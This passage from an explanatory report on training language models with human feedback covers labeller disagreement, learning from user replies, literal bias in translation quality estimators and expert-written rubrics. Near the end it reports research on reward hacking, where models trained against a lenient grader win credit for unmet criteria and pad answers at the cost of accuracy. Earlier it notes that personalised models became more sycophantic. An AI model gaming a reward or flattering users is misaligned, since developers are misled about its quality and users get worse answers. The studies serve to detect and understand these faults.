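| List | 40% (over plain "Yes") | 0% (over "Yes, unless") | 20% |

If labellers compare each pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by the last column, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. "Yes, unless" therefore gets the highest score, although 60% of labellers prefer the plain "Yes" to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that reward models follow this rule when their training data pools labellers with different preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to.

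Most people may want a compromise from an assistant that knows nothing about them. But the result depends on which answers the model produced for ranking, and the plain "Yes" would have won without the third answer.

Some apparent conflicts come from asking labellers to pick only one winner. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and for 79.4% of them at least two people accepted more than one answer. Where groups do want different things, *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes sorting labellers into groups, learning each group's preferences separately and training the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In its experiments, this helped a minority that a single reward model served poorly. However, someone still has to decide that the worst-served group should come first.

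### Recording who prefers what

Unless developers record who made each choice, they can't tell whether people disagree with one another or individuals are undecided. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 models after filling in a profile. The participants often discussed values or controversial subjects, and they rated the models' answers on a sliding scale.

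In PRISM, the ranking of the models changed depending on who rated them. Compared with its overall position, Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, while Mistral-7b rose seven among those in Africa. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice from the four offered. Choosing a model based on the ratings of 100 white participants served the US sample well on average but left non-white participants worse off. PRISM covers only English speakers who do paid online tasks, so it probably understates how much preferences vary.

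Recruiting more varied people doesn't help if the answers they see are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model offers only secular replies, comparing them can't reveal this difference in preference.

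To measure the problem, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as tradition or secular reasoning. Their choices varied widely within every country. The 21 models tested gave English answers whose values matched only 41% of participants' preferences. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included at least one with traditional values. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values".

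That change in the prompt made a large difference to training. Models fine-tuned on the usual sets barely moved towards the values the researchers were trying to teach, but those fine-tuned on the varied sets beat the original model in around 70% to 90% of comparisons. A language model picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the varied sets made the preferences learnable, but not whether users were happier. The researchers then used varied sets to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

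With such records, a developer could train a model to suit each user, as Gârbacea recommends, within safety limits that apply to everyone. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this by inviting 530 PRISM participants back two years later. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

| Model | Share of first answers chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a learned profile of each participant | 31.8% |
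| Fine-tuned on everyone's preferences pooled | 28.5% |
| Original Llama model | 22.0% |
| Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from pooled training. After longer conversations, participants rated the individually tuned model only 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Pooling may work better than the 60 to 40 case suggests because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so one model can learn what suits each kind of question. The adapted prompts did badly largely because they led to shorter answers.

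This experiment weakens the case for individual training but doesn't settle the question. The median PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that many of these compared answers too similar to reveal much. The fine-tuned models also became more sycophantic, a trait that participants rewarded.

### Learning from users' own replies

Users' follow-up messages can show what they expected, so labellers don't have to guess. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. The complaint shows that this user wanted only "yes" or "no", and nobody had to rank answers to find that out.

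Kleine Buening and colleagues turned such messages into a training signal. They showed the model the original conversation together with the complaint and calculated how likely it would now be to write each token of its earlier answer. The signal for token *i* of an answer *y*, given the conversation *x* and the follow-up *o*, is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})}$$

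If the complaint reduces the probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal there is about −2.3, and training makes that continuation less likely. Training makes tokens more likely when the complaint raises their probability. The model therefore gets feedback on individual tokens, whereas a comparison gives feedback only on the whole answer.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations between users and ChatGPT models. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost about a point on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The Olmo 3 models changed little. The method also adapted models to individual preferences in tests with simulated users.

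Users may not like a system that learns from their conversations. In the *PRISM-X* survey, Kirk and colleagues found that people were more comfortable with methods that asked for their preferences than with methods that inferred them. Respondents considered chat history useful but felt it gave them less control.

Useful follow-ups are also scarce. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 4% contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users to find out why, then built a chat interface that helps people give feedback. In a trial, 20 participants gave more and better feedback with it than with the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Without such help, a model trained on follow-ups learns mainly from users who bother to complain, and misses those like the tenant who gives up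 on a bad draft and rewrites the email by hand.

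## Teaching translation beyond the literal

The tenant can judge whether a new draft of the email is better, but people who ask for a translation often can't read one of the two languages, so they may not notice a mistake. Developers therefore rely on people who know both languages to write and judge translations. Those translations and judgments can teach a model to stay too close to the original wording.

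### Three versions of one sentence

When the Spanish sentence "Marta me dio calabazas" refers to a romantic rejection, a translator into English has at least three options.

| Approach | English version | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | "Marta gave me pumpkins" | The image | The meaning, for anyone who doesn't know the Spanish saying |
| Paraphrase | "Marta turned me down" | The meaning | The image and the joking tone |
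| Equivalent idiom | "Marta gave me the brush-off" | The meaning and the informal tone | The image, and perhaps some fairness to Marta, who now sounds curt |

The best choice depends on the reader, the register and the purpose of the text. In a witness statement, "turned me down" is safest, because "brush-off" suggests a rudeness the witness may not have meant. Between friends, the English idiom may sound more natural. In a novel where the speaker's friends later leave a pumpkin on his doorstep, the translator has to mention pumpkins, perhaps by adding a few words to explain the saying. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) quotes the German philosopher Friedrich Schleiermacher, who wrote in 1813 that a translator moves either the reader towards the writer or the writer towards the reader.

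A single *reference*, a human translation used as the model answer, can't define success because, as Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) point out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, the set of correct translations is large and usually unknown. Yet researchers have long scored systems with formulas such as BLEU, which counts shared words much as ROUGE does for summaries. Suppose the reference is "Marta turned me down". The wrong translation "Marta gave me pumpkins" shares two of its four words with the reference, while the correct "Marta gave me the brush-off" shares two of its five, so counting shared words would rank the wrong one higher.

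A single reference also limits what a model can learn. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which literary translation systems trained on several references mostly did better than systems trained on one.

### Measuring translationese

Translations often have an unnatural wording that researchers call *translationese*. For example, a close translation of the German phrase "mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen" is "gain more quality of life", but an English writer would put "improve the quality of life". *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often produce such phrases despite processing so much ordinary prose in pretraining, and traced part of the problem to the human translations that developers use for fine-tuning.

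The researchers collected 200 English documents to translate into Chinese and 100 German ones to translate into English, ranging from news to forum posts. Five models, including GPT-4 and two versions of ALMA, a model specialised in translation, produced 2,700 translations under several prompts. Three expert translators then marked every stretch of text that sounded unnatural, either because a sentence kept the structure of the original or because a phrase was too literal. The researchers averaged the marked share of each translation over the three translators and counted translationese as significant if the average was above 20%.

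By that standard, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones had significant translationese. With a plain prompt to translate into Chinese, the figure was 36% for the larger ALMA model and 76% for Mistral-7B, a small general model. The translators marked unnatural sentence structure about twice as often as unnatural phrases in Chinese, and five times as often in English.

Asking for a natural style in the prompt did not reliably help, and in one test it raised GPT-4's share of affected translations from 50% to 53%. Asking GPT-4 to translate and then polish the result worked better, cutting the share from 43% to 25%. GPT-4 could therefore write more naturally than it did when simply told to translate.

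Pretrained models also carry information about which translations sound natural. Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to calculate the perplexity of each translation without the original text. Perplexity measures how improbable the words are according to the model's probabilities, and it tended to be higher for translations in which the translators had marked more text. "Gain more quality of life" had a perplexity of 620.5, compared with 27.6 for "improve the quality of life".

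### How human translations teach the fault

ALMA's training data came from collections that researchers had built to test earlier translation systems. The three translators examined 500 of these examples and marked more than a fifth of the text as translationese in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the demonstrated words, even when they are stiff. The human translations were meant to show the model what a good translation sounds like, but over a third of those sampled were stiff themselves. Working conditions may be one reason. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* cites another 2024 study, which found that reference translations produced under normal limits on time and effort were markedly worse than those produced with targeted expert effort.

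To test whether the training translations were responsible, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same source texts with three different sets of translations. One set contained the original human translations. For another, GPT-4 polished the human translations, and for the last it translated the source texts from scratch. The expert translators ranked the resulting Llama models' output for naturalness, with 1 as the best rank:

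| Translations used for training | Average rank, English to Chinese | Average rank, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original human translations | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4's own translations | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Human translations polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Polishing also lowered the perplexity of the models' output by nearly 8 points on average in each direction. Training on GPT-4's own translations brought no consistent reduction, so the benefit did not come simply from imitating a stronger model. One German test sentence used the verb "aufwarten mit" ("to offer"), which splits to leave "warten" ("to wait") as a separate word. The model trained on the original translations wrote that some amplifiers "wait with an authenticity", while the one trained on polished translations wrote that they "deliver a level of authenticity".

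A simpler remedy was to discard the training examples whose translations had the highest perplexity. Removing the worst 20% improved both naturalness and an automatic estimate of quality. Naturalness kept improving up to about 40%, but discarding too many examples made both measures worse. Polishing also lowered perplexity in translations from English into German, Russian, Czech and Icelandic, by 7.6 points on average.

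Only the translations differed between training runs, so the experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning data affects how natural a model sounds. It doesn't establish why GPT-4 produces translationese, because GPT-4's training data is not public. Li and colleagues note that pretraining and reinforcement learning may also contribute.

Fine-tuning on human translations does not always make a model more literal. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA handled idioms as well or better after such fine-tuning. One measure was whether its output contained words from a literal translation of the idiom. This result is compatible with the findings on translationese, because the expert translators had mostly marked sentence structure, which a test of idioms doesn't measure.

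A model can also fail on idioms because its training gives them too little weight. In an experiment with artificial data, Liu, Chaudhary and Neubig (2023), in *Crossing the Threshold*, found a tipping point at which translation models began to choose the idiomatic meaning by default. On real sentences in French, Finnish and Japanese, they gave possible idioms more weight in the loss and had the model retrieve related examples. These techniques improved a strong model's accuracy on idiomatic sentences by up to 13 percentage points.

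### Marking errors by type and severity

To find out whether such remedies work, someone has to judge the translations. Asking for one overall score leaves each judge to decide how much a slight inaccuracy matters compared with an awkward phrase. Freitag and colleagues instead used a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators highlight each error with the whole document in view. They give it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. Each error then adds points:

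| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| A matter of taste | 0 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Passage too garbled to mark separate errors | 25 |

In a chatty letter, "Marta gave me pumpkins" would get 5 penalty points for a major mistranslation. "Marta declined my romantic overtures" might get 1 for style, and "Marta turned me down" would get none. Translators mark at most five errors in each segment, usually a sentence, so a segment's total runs from 0 to 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which separated the systems and gave stable rankings.

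They then compared this method with simpler ratings, using news translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. Six professionals for each language pair marked errors. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6. The German set included one human version that linguists had produced by rewording an existing translation as much as possible.

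| English-to-German translation | Crowd rating (higher is better) | Professional rating (higher is better) | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Reworded human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |

Crowd workers rated the reworded translation below the best machine translation, while both groups of professionals rated it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. Professionals who mark errors also have to point to something wrong, so they are less likely to penalise a translation just for departing from the original wording.

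Error marking still involves judgement. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of professionals in this study was 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, higher than with simpler scoring methods. The work is also expensive, as Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs about 950 marked segments per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

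Translators would struggle to mark where an error begins and ends in slang, poetry and cultural references, because a misunderstanding there often affects the whole sentence. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore used a five-point scale for these translations in *Beyond Literal Mapping*.

### Estimators that prefer the literal version

Professionals can't score every translation that a model produces in training, so researchers have built automatic *quality estimators*. An estimator takes the original text and a translation and predicts the score a person would give, without needing a reference translation. Like a reward model, it learns from human judgements, but usually from scores instead of comparisons. Two widely used families are COMET, which includes COMET-Kiwi, and Google's MetricX.

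Tian and colleagues tested automatic measures against 7,530 human scores for translations between Chinese and English. Older measures often gave high scores to literal translations with the wrong meaning and low scores to idiomatic translations. General language models did better as judges, but they missed slang that appeared after their training. An automatic judge that could search the web and compare translations matched the human scores more closely.

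Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) tested directly for literal bias in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*. They collected 163 examples, each pairing an English sentence containing an idiom with a literal and an idiomatic translation into one of nine languages. For "when pigs fly", the literal French version has pigs flying, while the idiomatic one uses the French saying about hens having teeth. They also joined these sentences into longer passages and ran 11 conventional estimators and 10 language models on both versions.

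For each estimator and language, they divided the average score of the literal translations by that of the idiomatic ones. MetricX predicts error points, so for MetricX they turned the fraction upside down. In either case, a ratio above 1 means that the estimator prefers literal translations. The results for five of the estimators show how widely they differed:

| Estimator | Lowest ratio in any language | Highest ratio in any language |
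|---|---|---|
| COMET-Kiwi, 2022 version | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| MetricX-23, smallest version | 1.30 | 2.29 |
| MetricX-24, middle version | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| MetricX-24, largest version | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a general language model | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Most of the 21 systems preferred literal translations in at least some languages. Only the last three in the table preferred idiomatic ones in all nine. In a harder test, the estimators scored four versions of each three-sentence passage, with zero, one, two or three sentences translated literally. Gemma 4 31B usually ranked the four versions correctly, but the largest MetricX-24 model often confused the versions with one and two literal sentences.

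Larger estimators generally did better, probably because a system can't work out an idiom's meaning from its words and has to memorise it. Training data also matters, since MetricX-24 did much better than MetricX-23 at the same sizes. Marmonier and colleagues suggest that MetricX-24 may have learned from more error marking by professionals. If some of the older human scores favoured literal translations, as the crowd ratings did, estimators would have learned that preference, though the study did not test this.

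The test has weaknesses. All the source sentences were in English, and the researchers and their colleagues wrote the translations without a formal check. Some literal translations are also less wrong than others. For example, the literal Spanish version of a warning against putting all your eggs in one basket is close to a saying that Spanish speakers use. Such cases could explain some of the ratios near 1, but are unlikely to explain the ratios close to 2 that several estimators produced for Greek.

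### Using an estimator as a reward

A literal bias does more harm when a developer uses the score as a training reward. Suppose a model writes "Marta turned me down" nine times as often as "Marta gave me pumpkins", but an estimator scores the first at 0.7 and the second at 0.8. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of weight β multiplies the odds in favour of the second answer by *e* to the power 0.1/β. If β is 0.02, the factor is about 148, and the over-optimised model gives the literal translation about 16 times as often as the correct one.

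Developers already train on such scores. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026), half of the reward came from COMET-Kiwi and half from a measure of how similar the original and the translation are in meaning. The similarity measure was meant to stop the model from producing fluent but unfaithful text, not to correct a preference for literal wording.

A biased estimator can still be a useful reward. In *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats*, Agarwal, He and colleagues (2026) used quality estimators as the reward for training models to translate idioms. They report that idiom translation improved by 14 points and that general translation improved too. An estimator's average preference therefore doesn't determine what a model will learn. Training compares the translations that the model produces, which may include clumsy or mistaken paraphrases as well as literal versions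 and good ones.

Another approach is to combine several rewards. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google trained a translation model with four scores as rewards. One came from the largest MetricX-24 model, which predicts professional error marks, and another penalised wording that did not sound like a native speaker's. Professional translators then marked errors in translations for ten language pairs. The 27-billion-parameter model did better than Gemma 3, on which it was based, in seven of them. Results barely changed for the two pairs with German as the target language, and they got worse for Japanese to English because the model mistranslated more names. On a separate test, MetricX scores improved in all 55 language pairs, but this is weaker evidence because MetricX had supplied part of the reward.

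A developer can also tell a language model acting as judge which errors to penalise. The scoring guide in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) gives the lowest of five marks to a translation that conveys only an idiom's literal meaning.

### What readers of novels prefer

A literary translation can convey the meaning correctly and still be unpleasant to read. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI translations of 15 recent novels into English, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. The human translations were published in 2025 or 2026, so the AI models were less likely to have trained on them. For the AI versions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 drafted, reviewed and revised a translation of each novel's opening, about 8,000 words long.

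Fifteen keen readers each judged two novels, and every novel had two readers. They read both versions of each opening in full without knowing which was which. At least a day later, they compared the versions side by side in passages of about 300 words. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole openings, which could be due to chance, and in 522 of 772 passage comparisons, which was statistically significant.

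In the 19 readings that favoured the human version, readers commented on how smoothly it read in 15 and how easy it was to follow in 8. The most common complaint about the AI versions was their sentence structure, which came up in half of the 30 readings. Readers who preferred an AI version often called it enjoyable or praised its richer wording. The AI translations were also less consistent in quality. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of AI passages, compared with 12% of human ones.

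The AI version won between 4% and 88% of the passage comparisons, depending on the novel. The two readers of each novel chose the same version overall for only 6 of the 15 novels.

Readers were also poor at recognising the AI version, picking it out in only 17 of 30 comparisons. In 28 of the 30, they believed the version they preferred was the human one. Some may have liked a version more because they thought a person had written it, while others may have assumed that the better version was human.

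Readers preferred human translations much more strongly in other languages. Five readers compared versions of two novels in Spanish, French, Polish or Japanese, and chose the human translation for 103 of 111 passages. They often complained of translationese. The AI version used a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles" where the human translator had used the Polish word for "obituary". The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few readers and books.

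The AI translations scored higher than the human ones on all three automatic measures in the main study. On COMET-Kiwi they averaged 0.76, against 0.72 for the human translations, but readers tended to choose the translations it scored lower. One of the other measures was not a fair test, because the AI system had used a modified version of that measure to review its own drafts.

### Fluency and faithfulness

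COMET-Kiwi's scores might conflict with readers' choices because fluent English has to depart somewhat from the original. Griebel and Underwood looked for this trade-off in 130,486 paragraphs from 106 older novels in 16 languages. The translations came from people, Google Translate and a small version of TranslateGemma.

To measure fluency without the influence of subject matter, the researchers replaced every word with its part of speech. "Alyosha asked quickly" became a proper noun, a past-tense verb and an adverb. They trained a classifier to tell translations apart from novels written in English between 1800 and 1930, and it was 76% accurate. The more a translated paragraph resembled the English novels, the higher its fluency score. They measured faithfulness with the 2022 version of COMET-Kiwi.

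After allowing for paragraph length, fluency and faithfulness scores were very weakly correlated. More fluent paragraphs scored slightly lower on faithfulness in human translations (−0.08) and Google Translate (−0.05), but not in TranslateGemma (0.01).

Even the weak pattern in human translations has two possible explanations. Translators may give up some meaning to write natural English, or they may keep the meaning and lose points for departing from the original's wording. Griebel and Underwood also consider the second explanation possible, and the idiom study gives it some support, since the same version of COMET-Kiwi gave higher scores to literal translations in all nine languages. To tell the two apart, researchers would need bilingual readers to judge whether the fluent paragraphs had lost any meaning.

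## Scoring criteria written by professionals

Developers pay doctors, lawyers and bankers to write a separate rubric for each prompt, because a good answer about chest pain has little in common with a good answer about a tax deadline. Translators who mark errors, by contrast, use the same categories and point values for every text, since a mistranslation is a fault in any translation.

### Why developers wanted more than a preference

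A rubric directly states a doctor's reasons for preferring one answer to another. Without one, a reward model has to infer those reasons from many comparisons, which record only the doctor's choices. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models often pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons, which few doctors have time to supply.

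Written criteria also help a developer find where a model fails, which is more useful than knowing that it placed low in a ranking. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes rankings based on users' preferences as coarse and hard to interpret. It groups its own criteria by the skill each one tests, and in a group about international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16.

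### Writing and reviewing a rubric

PRBench, from Scale AI, contains 1,100 questions about law and finance, with 19,356 criteria for scoring the answers. The company recruited 182 professionals. Those working on law had a law degree, and those working on finance had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Each wrote questions that they, their colleagues or their clients would really ask. In about 30% of cases, the expert first talked with a chat model for several turns to build the background.

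The expert then wrote 10 to 30 criteria, each with a whole-number weight from −10 to 10. Positive weights go to things a good answer should contain, and negative weights to faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. To keep the weights consistent, the expert first chose one of six levels for each criterion, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range.

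Each criterion had to test a single thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and include all the information needed to judge it. For example, "Says that the deadline is 30 days" would meet the last requirement, but "Gives the correct deadline" would not, because the grader would have to know the deadline already.

A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automatic check looked for criteria that broke the rules. Finally, experts who had not written the task judged 93.9% of the criteria to be justified. This suggests the lists contain few errors, but it is weaker evidence that they are complete, because approving a sensible criterion is easier than noticing a missing one.

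Other projects write rubrics differently. For *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research, experts drafted the rubrics, GPT-5.4 refined them, and at least three more experts reviewed the result. Gunjal and colleagues start each rubric from an ideal answer. In the ideal answer to one of their medical examples, the patient's calculated need is 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the recommended dose for the first four hours is only about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for the smaller dose and 4 for explaining the reduction.

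### From criteria to a score

A *grading model*, which is a language model with instructions to apply the rubric, decides whether each criterion describes the answer. In PRBench, the score for an answer is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, g_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *g*ᵢ is 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator is the most points an answer could earn, so a perfect answer scores 1. An answer with enough faults scores below zero.

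Suppose a labeller writes a rubric for the tenant's request to improve the boiler email, and a model produces three drafts:

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the tenant has already reported the fault twice | +8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asks the landlord for a repair date | +6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is civil | +4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has fewer than 150 words | +2 | Yes | Yes | No |
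| States a fact that the tenant didn't supply | −7 | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | 12/20 = 0.60 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

Draft B says that the boiler has been broken "for three weeks", which the tenant never said, but it still beats Draft A. If the penalty were −9, Draft B would score 0.55 and come last. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how many good points can make up for an invented fact.

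A benchmark averages these scores over all its prompts. In training, the score serves as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm made answers more likely if they scored above the group's average. The three drafts average about 0.72, so training on them would favour Draft C over the other two.

### What expert-written benchmarks measure

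The best-known benchmark of this kind is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. PRBench, by Akyürek and colleagues, followed in November 2025. Among the 20 models they tested, the top scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, falling to 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half of the questions.

These scores depend on the grading model, so Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade the same answers to 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, and OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with them at 0.60, so a cheap model could stand in for a second expert. But the experts agreed only moderately, even though the criteria were meant to have answers most readers would accept.

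A rubric also makes a grading model more reliable. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, a grading model's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. Someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for grading without a rubric, so better instructions might have narrowed the difference.

By April 2026, a model was scoring higher than physicians on *HealthBench Professional*, a harder successor to HealthBench with rubrics that physicians wrote and revised over several rounds. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored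 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. It also deliberately included a large share of difficult conversations, so the scores don't measure how often a model gives good advice in ordinary use.

Most work has no benchmark like this. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks of practical tasks, not all of them scored with rubrics, to a US government list of 18,797 job tasks. Only 924 of those tasks had at least five matching prompts. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks well, for example, but hardly cover those of legal secretaries. Mercor makes benchmarks itself, and acknowledges that leaving benchmarks off its list makes coverage look lower than it is.

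### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics also work as a training signal. They used several methods to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, then scored each trained version on 1,000 other prompts using the physicians' rubrics.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, for the model to imitate | 20.4% |
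| One overall grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| One overall grade, with an ideal answer for the grader to consult | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without an ideal answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from an ideal answer | 35.9% |

In the last three rows, the grading model read the whole rubric and then gave one grade, so these runs differ from the second row mainly in the information the grader had. Physicians' rubrics raised the score by 11 points. An ideal answer alone provided most of that gain, and a rubric that a model wrote from an ideal answer was about as useful as the physicians' rubrics. Most of the benefit apparently came from written expert knowledge, and setting it out as criteria added a smaller amount.

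The test favours rubric training because both reward the same kind of thoroughness. Gunjal and colleagues therefore also trained models on science questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on overall grades, so rubric training can also help on tests that don't use rubrics.

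*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares rubrics with reward models. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 requests from real users. A large model then scored pairs of answers against the checklists, with help from small programs for items such as counting letters. The researchers used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answers. This raised Qwen's score from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, which measures how many of a request's requirements an answer meets. Training on the choices of two leading reward models gave 82.0 and 83.5, and training on the large model's overall grades gave 76.1.

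The checklists raised the average score on IFEval, which tests explicit instructions, from 77.3 to 78.6, while both reward models lowered it to about 76. But one of the reward models did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval's overall comparisons. Checklists seem to help most when the user has stated what they want.

Rubrics can also supplement a program that checks answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when it leads to the right result.

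### When the grading model misreads a criterion

A model that trains against a rubric learns whatever the grading model accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with two graders. GPT-4o-mini was cheap but often wrong, and GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated what share three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all rejected.

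With the weaker grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so most of the apparent late progress was false. With the stronger grader, the share did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader both in training and in their main tests, so some of the improvement they measured may also be false.

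Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. The examples here apply their types to the boiler email:

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of what the criterion requires | 36.0% | The criterion requires both earlier reports and their dates, and the email gives no dates |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | "As you know, the boiler is still broken" counts as mentioning two reports |
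| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | "Please look into this soon" counts as asking for a repair date |

The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting up criteria should prevent many mistakes of the first type, which is one reason for PRBench's rule that each criterion should test a single thing. Experts don't always follow this rule. For example, one criterion in a sample PRBench rubric gives 10 points for stating all four steps that a bank should take.

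Another precaution is to give the grading model examples of experts' assessments to follow. *Xpertbench* (2026) does this, using 15 to 40 criteria per task.

### Satisfying the list without serving the reader

A grader can read every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger grader and had the three strong models compare its answers with those it gave before training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

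The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A comparable email to the landlord would mention both reports and request a date, but it would also quote the housing regulations, explain how boilers work and run to three pages.

The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In the model-written rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to checking that statements were true or that something was absent. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, giving these checks 22.5% of the weight in their rubrics. An expert who can list the facts an answer needs can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble. The imbalance may also help explain the physicians' low score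 on *HealthBench Professional*, because a doctor writing to a colleague tends to leave out what the colleague already knows.

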